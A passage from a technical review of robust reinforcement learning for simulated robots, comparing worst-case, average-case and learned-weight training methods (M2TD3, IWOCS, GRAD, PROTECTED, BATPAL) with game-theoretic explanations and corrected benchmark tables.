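They took all scores except their own from Tanabe and colleagues, and they appear to have mixed up the units in five of the eleven worst-case rows. On Ant 3, for example, M2TD3's score is 0.10 thousand and TD3's is −0.99 hundred. Domain randomisation's published score of 0.61 comes from treating both as thousands, and the correct value is −1.11. Correcting all five rows lowers domain randomisation's average over the eleven tasks from 0.70 to 0.28. The HalfCheetah 3 row, where domain randomisation scores 1.10 and M2TD3 scores 1.00, is correct. This lead equals 160 points, with a standard error of 218.

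The next table converts the IWOCS scores back into points, so they are approximate. Each cell gives the worst case and then the mean.

| Task | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | IWOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 1,640 / 6,320 | 4,130 / 5,440 | 900 / 5,530 |
| Ant 3 | −320 / 3,620 | 100 / 2,660 | −520 / 2,630 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,120 / 5,790 | 2,610 / 4,350 | 1,830 / 6,260 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 1,090 / 5,540 | 930 / 3,790 | 250 / 6,190 |
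| Hopper 2 | 468 / 1,890 | 533 / 2,510 | 3,270 / 3,730 |
| Hopper 3 | 210 / 1,500 | 284 / 850 | 1,270 / 3,340 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 73,100 / 106,000 | 65,000 / 97,000 | 63,800 / 133,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 54,100 / 104,000 | 62,000 / 109,000 | 68,800 / 163,000 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 57 / 918 | 356 / 613 | 998 / 1,000 |
| Walker 2 | 2,310 / 4,540 | 3,140 / 4,720 | 3,800 / 5,000 |
| Walker 3 | 1,320 / 4,480 | 1,940 / 4,270 | 3,890 / 5,860 |

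IWOCS has the highest worst-case return of the three methods in six tasks and the lowest in the other five. On Hopper 2, its worst-case return is six times M2TD3's. But it has the highest mean return in nine of the eleven tasks, even though it isn't trained to maximize the mean, so much of its advantage probably comes from something other than the worst-case objective.

One likely source is that IWOCS can partly recognise the physics. For each setting it has trained on, a network predicts the robot's next state, and IWOCS ignores that setting's critic whenever the last prediction was too far off. If no critic passes, the default policy takes over. The check is meant to avoid using critics in unfamiliar states, but it also responds to unfamiliar physics. The policies from domain randomisation and M2TD3 receive only the current state, without this information. IWOCS also uses SAC instead of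 TD3 as its learning algorithm.

The search can stop too early. On HumanoidStandup 2, four of ten runs ended after one new policy because the search returned the same worst setting as before. The combined policy scored 56,700 at that setting, the same as the default policy, which suggests that the program was still using the default policy there. The other six runs ended with worst-case returns between 68,800 and 74,600.

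### When the uncertainty set is too wide

The two Half-Cheetah tasks with one uncertain parameter differ only in their maximum friction, which is 4 in one and 3 in the other, so they show how much preparing for extreme settings can reduce performance. M2TD3's mean is 3,890 on the wider range and 6,000 on the narrower one. These means are not directly comparable, because the wider range includes harder settings, but they allow a fair estimate of the reduction.

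Seven of the ten grid points on the wider range have a friction below 3. The other three each contribute at least the worst-case return of 3,140, so the seven can average at most

$$\frac{10\times 3{,}890-3\times 3{,}140}{7}\approx 4{,}210.$$

The policies trained on the narrower range averaged 6,000 at similar settings. Preparing for friction between 3 and 4 therefore lowered M2TD3's return at ordinary friction values by about 30% or more, and domain randomisation's by at least 12%.

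Letting the physics change during an episode also widens the uncertainty set. Tanabe and colleagues compared the DDPG version of their method, which assumes one fixed setting per episode, with M3DDPG, which assumes the physics can change to the worst setting at every time step. The setting stayed fixed during each test episode, and the method that assumed this had the higher worst-case return in 17 of the 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah 1, its worst-case return was 2,240, compared with −130 for M3DDPG. Planning for an adversary stronger than the real one also lowered the mean return on that task, from 3,500 to 1,010.

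A training range can also be in the wrong place, so that it excludes the normal robot. In Hopper 2 and Hopper 3, the torso mass varies from 0.1 to 3, but the normal Hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53.

### Physics that changes slowly

Real parameters often lie between these two extremes. A rod's mass changes as it wears down, but it doesn't cross its whole range in a fraction of a second. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits how far the adversary can move the parameters at each step. It scales each parameter's range to run from 0 to 1 and allows a change of at most 0.001 per step, so crossing the full range takes at least 1,000 steps, which is a whole episode.

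Adding this limit to M2TD3's training gives TC-M2TD3. An "oracle" version also tells the policy the true parameters. The researchers froze all the finished policies and trained a new attacker against each for five million steps, under the same limit. The table compares the results with those on the usual grid of fixed settings. The scores use the same scale as the IWOCS paper and are averages over five robots:

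| Method | Slow attacker | Worst fixed setting | Mean over fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| TC-M2TD3 with oracle | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

TC-M2TD3 does far better than M2TD3 against the slow attacker and on the mean. At the worst fixed setting the two do equally well overall, but on the Ant TC-M2TD3 scores −0.06 and M2TD3 scores 1.00.

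Domain randomisation also beats M2TD3 against the slow attacker on four robots out of five. This is weak evidence that average-case training protects better against a trained adversary, because the attacker was probably too slow to do much harm. The scores against it are almost the same as the mean scores over fixed settings, and bear little relation to the scores at the worst setting. If an episode begins at a random setting, as in the paper's separate test with random changes, the attacker may need hundreds of steps to reach a dangerous one. The attack then mostly measures average performance, where domain randomisation is expected to do well.

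### What caution costs in average return

In the seven tasks where M2TD3 had the better worst case and domain randomisation the better mean, the results of Tanabe and colleagues put a price on caution:

| Task | Mean return given up | Worst-case return gained | Break-even weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 740 | 330 | 69% |
| Ant 2 | 880 | 2,490 | 26% |
| Ant 3 | 960 | 420 | 70% |
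| HalfCheetah 2 | 1,440 | 490 | 75% |
| Hopper 3 | 650 | 74 | 90% |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 305 | 299 | 50% |
| Walker 3 | 210 | 620 | 25% |

The last column applies to a designer who scores each policy by a weighted average of its worst-case and mean returns. On Ant 2, M2TD3 is the better choice if the worst case has a weight above 26%. On Hopper 3, the weight would have to exceed 90%, and the worst-case gain is small, at only 1.7 standard errors. The loss in mean return includes the effects of imperfect training, so a better algorithm might reduce it. On HalfCheetah 1, M2TD3's mean return was 2,040 points lower, with no improvement in the worst case.

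The user-oriented objective of You and colleagues lets the designer set a similar weight before training by choosing b, which controls the degree of caution. The worst tenth of the settings has a total weight of 1 − 0.9ᵇ⁺¹, which is 10% for b = 0, 19% for b = 1, 47% for b = 5 and 89% for b = 20.

You et al. train on this objective by dividing the uncertainty set into small blocks and running the policy at one setting in each. They sort the blocks by return, weight each by its rank and probability, and update the policy on the weighted sum. To come within ε of the best policy for d uncertain parameters, the number of blocks has to grow in proportion to 1/εᵈ, so halving ε for three parameters takes eight times as many blocks. A second version of the algorithm doesn't need to know how likely each setting is, but the bound on its computation grows in proportion to 1/ε²ᵈ⁺⁴, so halving ε for three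 parameters multiplies that bound by 1,024. They report that on six MuJoCo tasks their method roughly matched the best existing methods on both the mean and the worst case, and beat them on the user-oriented objective, which none of the other methods trained for.

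## Can the weights on the adversaries be learned instead of fixed?

Average-case training gives each of n adversaries a weight of 1/n, and worst-k training gives 1/k to each of the k most harmful. In both cases the designer chooses the sizes of the weights in advance. A training program could instead search for the weights. Game theory gives a reason to try this, because if both sides may use mixtures, the best worst-case solution is also the best for some weighted average over the adversaries.

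### The least favourable mixture

Suppose there are finitely many policies and adversaries, and let Rᵢⱼ be the return of policy i against adversary j. The designer chooses a mixture x, so the robot draws policy i with probability xᵢ at the start of each episode. An opponent chooses a mixture y of adversaries in the same way. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

$$\max_x\min_y\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,R_{ij}\;=\;\min_y\max_x\sum_{i,j}x_i\,y_j\,R_{ij}\;=\;v.$$

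The left side is the highest return the designer can guarantee by committing first. The right side is the lowest return the opponent can hold the designer to by committing first. With mixtures, it doesn't matter who commits first.

A mixture y* that attains the minimum on the right is a least favourable mixture, and no policy earns more than v on average against it. The designer's best worst-case mixture x* earns at least v against every adversary, and therefore against y*. This is the most any policy can earn against y*, so x* is a best response to it. Worst-case training is therefore a kind of average-case training in which the right weights still have to be found.

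In the wind example, bracing for one wind earns 10 if that wind blows and 0 if the other does, while careful walking earns 6 in either. Careful walking has the highest mean when the share of north wind, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, bracing for the more common wind averages more than 6, so the least favourable mixtures are those within the range.

A best response to these weights can still be unsafe if there is a tie. At p = 0.6, bracing north also averages 6, but its worst case is 0. Ties are unavoidable when the best worst-case solution is a mixture of policies. If careful walking earned 4 instead of 6, the designer would do best to choose between bracing north and south by coin toss before each episode, which guarantees an average of 5. The least favourable weights would then be an even split between the winds. Both braces are best responses to that split, but each has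 a worst case of 0 on its own, so the designer would need to keep both policies as well as learn the weights.

### How duplicates distort an equal average

Suppose nine adversaries in a population blow from the north and one from the south:

| Policy | Mean with equal weights | Mean with half the weight on the south wind | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brace north | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Brace south | 1 | 5 | 0 |
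| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, the best choice is to brace north, which has a worst case of 0. The nine northern adversaries can do no more harm than one could, so the extra copies affect each policy's average but not its minimum.

Learning adversaries can easily become near-copies of one another, because several random starts may lead to the same disturbance. With equal weights, the total weight on a disturbance then depends on how easily training finds it, regardless of how harmful it is. The worst-k objective corrects this only for a small k. The southern adversary needs a weight of at least 0.4, and the cap of 1/k allows this only if k is 1 or 2. Learned weights could give it 1/2 and each northern adversary 1/18.

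### Multiplicative weights

One simple rule for learning the weights multiplies the weight of each adversary j after every round by

$$e^{-\eta R_j}$$

and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Rⱼ is the current policy's return against adversary j, and η is a step size. Adversaries that hold the policy to a low return gain weight.

With the ten adversaries above, equal starting weights and η = 0.1, the best response at first is to brace north, which earns 10 against the nine northern adversaries and 0 against the southern one. The first update shrinks each northern weight from 0.1 to 0.037 and leaves the southern weight at 0.1. After rescaling, the southern adversary has 23% of the weight. Bracing north is still the best response, and a second update raises the southern share to 45%. Careful walking then becomes the best response. It earns 6 against every adversary, so the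 weights stop changing.

A large step size prevents this. With η = 1, the first update raises the southern share from 10% to 99.96%. The policy switches to bracing south, the next update restores the original weights, and the cycle repeats.

The general guarantee applies to a mixture of the policies from all the rounds, and the last policy may be much worse. If every policy is an exact best response to the current weights, returns lie between 0 and Rmax, and η suits the number of rounds T, an equal mixture of the T policies has a worst-case return of at least

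$$v-R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}.$$

For ten adversaries and Rmax = 10, 461 rounds guarantee a worst case within 0.5 of v. A thousand adversaries would require three times as many rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of adversaries, n.

With neural networks, we can't compute an exact best response, and even an approximate one takes a full training run. If every policy falls short of the best response by at most e, the guarantee drops by e. When a program takes only a few gradient steps per round, e is unknown. The rule also only reweights existing adversaries, so it doesn't protect against a disturbance that none of them produces.

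### Fictitious play

Fictitious play needs no step size. In each round, both sides play a best response to the average of what the other side has played so far. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update of a player's average strategy as

$$\pi_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{\text{BR}},$$

where π_BR is the new best response. Each past response has the same weight, but repeated responses add up. Duplicates are useful here, because a wind's share of the history is its learned weight.

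Suppose the policy braces north in the first round and the adversary chooses a north wind. In the second round, the policy braces north again and the adversary switches to a south wind. The winds so far are evenly split, so the policy responds by walking carefully. The adversary is responding to two rounds of bracing north, so it chooses a south wind again. South winds now make up two-thirds of the history, and the policy overshoots to bracing south. As the history grows, each round changes the averages less. In a finite zero-sum game, the worst-case return of the average policy approaches v.

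The theory also permits approximate best responses, provided that their errors shrink to zero over the rounds, but neural-network training does not ensure this. Storing the average is difficult too, because an ordinary network outputs a single bell curve over actions, which cannot represent a mixture of steady winds. Karthikeyan and Pant therefore use a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in several steps and can represent several distinct preferred actions. They report up to three times faster convergence than ordinary reinforcement learning methods and 30 times higher success rates on average. Their tasks are races and games between moving particles, so the results may not carry over to walking robots. A diffusion policy without memory also cannot keep to one wind direction for a whole episode.

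### Adding responses and solving again

The double oracle algorithm starts with short lists of policies and adversaries. It calculates the return for every pair, solves this small game for each side's best mixture, and adds to each list the best response to the other side's mixture. Then it solves the larger game.

The algorithm starts with bracing north and a north wind, then adds the south wind, and then bracing south. The game with these two braces and two winds has a value of 5, and both sides mix their options evenly. Careful walking earns 6 against the even mixture of winds, so the algorithm adds it too. Neither side can then improve, so the algorithm stops. Extra copies of the north wind would do no harm, because the solution could divide the north wind's weight among them.

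If each best response is exact, the algorithm solves any finite game, although it may have to list every policy first. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same idea to large games by training each best response with reinforcement learning. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adapts PSRO to robust control with a method called GRAD.

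GRAD provably reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length and each player has a finite list of actions, because every round that falls short of equilibrium adds at least one new deterministic policy and only finitely many exist. But even a robot with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ memoryless policies, about 10³⁰. The proof doesn't cover the MuJoCo robots, because they choose torques from a continuous range.

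The proof also assumes that every trained response is within ε/4 of the best one. If training misses the strongest disturbance, GRAD may find no improvement for the adversary and stop while the policies are still vulnerable. Testing the policies against fresh attackers has the same problem.

### GRAD on simulated robots

Liang and colleagues limit both the size of a disturbance and how much it can change from one step to the next. They argue that real disturbances, such as wind, change gradually. The maximum change is usually a fifth of the maximum size, so the adversary needs at least ten steps to go from a full disturbance in one direction to a full one in the opposite direction. In different experiments, the adversary alters what the policy observes, the robot's motor commands, or both.

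The researchers trained new attackers against the finished policies on the Hopper, Walker2d, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid robots. Under gradually changing attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest competitor's. Under attacks on motor commands, its lead on the Humanoid was 40% for gradual disturbances and 17% for disturbances that could change freely. For each method, they trained ten policies and reported the one with the median return under attack.

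These margins don't measure the effect of learned weights alone. GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, while the competitors that alternate between training the policy and training the adversary ran for 2 or 10 million. The main comparisons also don't include a population with equal weights. A direct test would train two policies against the same adversaries, one with equal weights and the other with the weights from GRAD's solution.

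Training also failed to find the strongest attacker at the looser limits on change. WocaR-PPO, an earlier defence, earned higher returns as the limit loosened, which cannot happen with ideal attackers.

### Sampling networks with Langevin dynamics

The methods so far keep lists of policies and adversaries. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, instead consider mixtures over all possible network parameters:

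$$\max_p\min_q\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim q}\bigl[R(\theta,\phi)\bigr].$$

No program can store such mixtures exactly, so they sample from them by adding random noise to each gradient step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta,\phi)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi.$$

Here ξ is a random vector from a standard normal distribution and ε sets the amount of noise. The adversary takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction. Over many steps against a fixed opponent, these updates visit parameters with high returns more often than others, so the visited networks form an approximate mixture.

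Kamalaruban and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the return function

$$f(\theta,\phi)=\theta^2\phi^2-\theta\phi.$$

The equilibrium is θ = φ = 0, with a return of 0. But both gradients are also zero wherever θφ = 0.5, and the return there is −0.25. The policy could raise its return by moving θ in either direction, but gradient steps leave θ unchanged. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient steps, in the limit of very small steps, end at one of these points whenever θφ starts above 0.5. With noise, θφ falls on average, from 0.5 to about 0.49 in two steps for η = 0.1, ε = 1 and equal parameters.

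The equilibrium in this example is a single policy and a single adversary, so the benefit comes from the noise and would exist without any mixture. Kamalaruban and colleagues say that their examples show more stable training rather than a better definition of the solution. Their program keeps running averages of each player's parameters and outputs one policy and one adversary, not a mixture. Averaging the parameters of a network that braces north and one that braces south may not give a useful network, let alone a mixture of the two.

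On eight MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, the final policies generally performed better under altered mass and friction than policies from two gradient methods. They also succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where an earlier method had failed. However, the researchers tried 24 combinations of noise settings for their own method and six for each competitor. When they removed the adversary and kept only the noise, the policies still performed as well as or better than those from adversarial training with ordinary gradients. Noise in the parameters may therefore explain much of the robustness.

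### Learning the weights after training

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) puts the weights on policies and keeps adjusting them while the robot is in use. Its method, PROTECTED, keeps a small set of non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. All three policies in the wind example are non-dominated, but if careful walking earned 4, a coin toss between the two braces would dominate it.

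PROTECTED extends the set by training a new policy together with an attacker, which is trained to find disturbances under which the new policy does much better than the best existing one. Each addition therefore covers a weakness of the current set. Some problems require a very large set. Liu and colleagues construct a problem in which any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies falls short against some attacker, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 20 steps, 2ᴴ is more than a million, although the proven shortfall is only a quarter of the maximum reward for one step.

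When the robot is in use, an algorithm called EXP3 draws one policy per episode and observes its return. It divides this return by the probability of having drawn that policy, adds the result to the policy's running total, and sets the new probabilities in proportion to

$$e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{total}}.$$

Suppose three policies start with a probability of one third each and η = 0.1. If the robot draws bracing north and earns the maximum return, scaled to 1, the algorithm divides that return by the policy's probability and credits the policy with 3. Its probability then rises to 40%. The division compensates for the robot trying some policies less often than others.

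If the wind always comes from the north, the robot gradually learns to brace north and earns close to 10 instead of 6. If the wind keeps changing, EXP3 still guarantees an average close to that of the best single policy in the set. If the set includes careful walking, the long-run average can't fall far below 6 whatever the wind does, though the robot may earn 0 in some episodes.

The guarantee takes effect slowly. For K policies and T episodes, the average shortfall is at most

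$$2\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

as a fraction of the maximum return. With five policies, this is 20% after 800 episodes, and reducing it to 5% takes almost 13,000. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues found the best policy within 800 episodes, but a real robot might not survive that many trials.

The table compares PROTECTED, with five policies, to two methods that train for the worst case. Each cell gives the return without an attack and then the lowest return under four kinds of attack on observations:

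| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR-PPO | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| Half-Cheetah | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED has the highest return in every cell. Its lead over WocaR-PPO under attack is large on Walker2d and Ant, but only about 1.4 standard errors on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, even when the standard error includes only the variation between test episodes.

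For the learned attacks, Liu and colleagues used the strongest of 108 trained adversaries. In a much larger search by Andam and colleagues, WocaR's return on the Hopper fell to 596, compared with 2,390 in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two papers may have tested different policies or attack limits, but stronger attackers might well lower PROTECTED's returns too.

### Did the worst-case methods stop in local optima?

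It is surprising that PROTECTED does better under the strongest attacks, since its competitors train for exactly those. Liu and colleagues suggest that worst-case training often stops in a local optimum, while PROTECTED moves on because each new policy must differ from the earlier ones in its returns. As evidence, they compare the median of 21 training runs with the best run, under an attack called PA-AD:

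| Task | PA-ATLA, median / best | WocaR-PPO, median / best | PROTECTED, median / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,521 / 3,129 | 2,579 / 3,284 | 2,896 / 3,057 |
| Walker2d | 2,248 / 3,561 | 2,722 / 4,239 | 5,803 / 6,052 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,840 / 4,260 | 4,269 / 4,579 | 4,411 / 4,533 |
| Ant | 2,986 / 3,529 | 3,164 / 4,273 | 4,312 / 4,406 |

(PROTECTED's medians come from the paper's main results. The appendix gives lower values for Walker2d and the Ant that exactly repeat WocaR-PPO's best results, evidently a copying error.)

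WocaR-PPO's best run beats PROTECTED's on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, so worst-case training can find very robust policies there. But WocaR-PPO's typical run ends well below its best, which supports the view that optimisation limits worst-case training more than the objective does. The weaker runs may have been stuck in local optima, or they may just have needed more time, and these results can't distinguish the two. PROTECTED's results may also vary less partly because it has five policies to choose from, so a single poor policy does less harm.

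In another comparison, the choice of policies in the set mattered more than the ability to reweight them. Liu and colleagues combined three finished policies from competing methods into one set and used EXP3 to choose among them. Under PA-AD, this set scored higher than WocaR-PPO alone by 48 points on Hopper, 436 on Walker2d, 59 on Half-Cheetah and 82 on Ant. PROTECTED's own set scored another 269, 2,645, 83 and 1,066 points higher, respectively.

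### Equal weights on different types of adversary

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, by Kazari and Dán (2026), instead keeps the weights on the adversaries equal and makes the adversaries differ from one another. Its training method, BATPAL, trains teams of cooperating agents in which an adversary may control one member. It measures how much an adversary lowers the return of a fixed reference team, divides the range of possible reductions into four bands, and trains one adversary per band to do as much harm as it can within that band.

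During the episode, a second network estimates which type of adversary is present, and the team's policy takes this estimate as an input. The team therefore starts with equal weights and revises them as it observes the adversary's behaviour.

In one StarCraft II scenario, BATPAL's team won 72% of games against a new adversary trained to minimise its return, while a team trained with RAP, which averages over a population, won 20%. BATPAL's win rate fell to 33% without the running estimate, and to 42% with four ready-made adversaries in place of the four bands. The running estimate and the bands evidently both helped here, even though the training weights were equal throughout.
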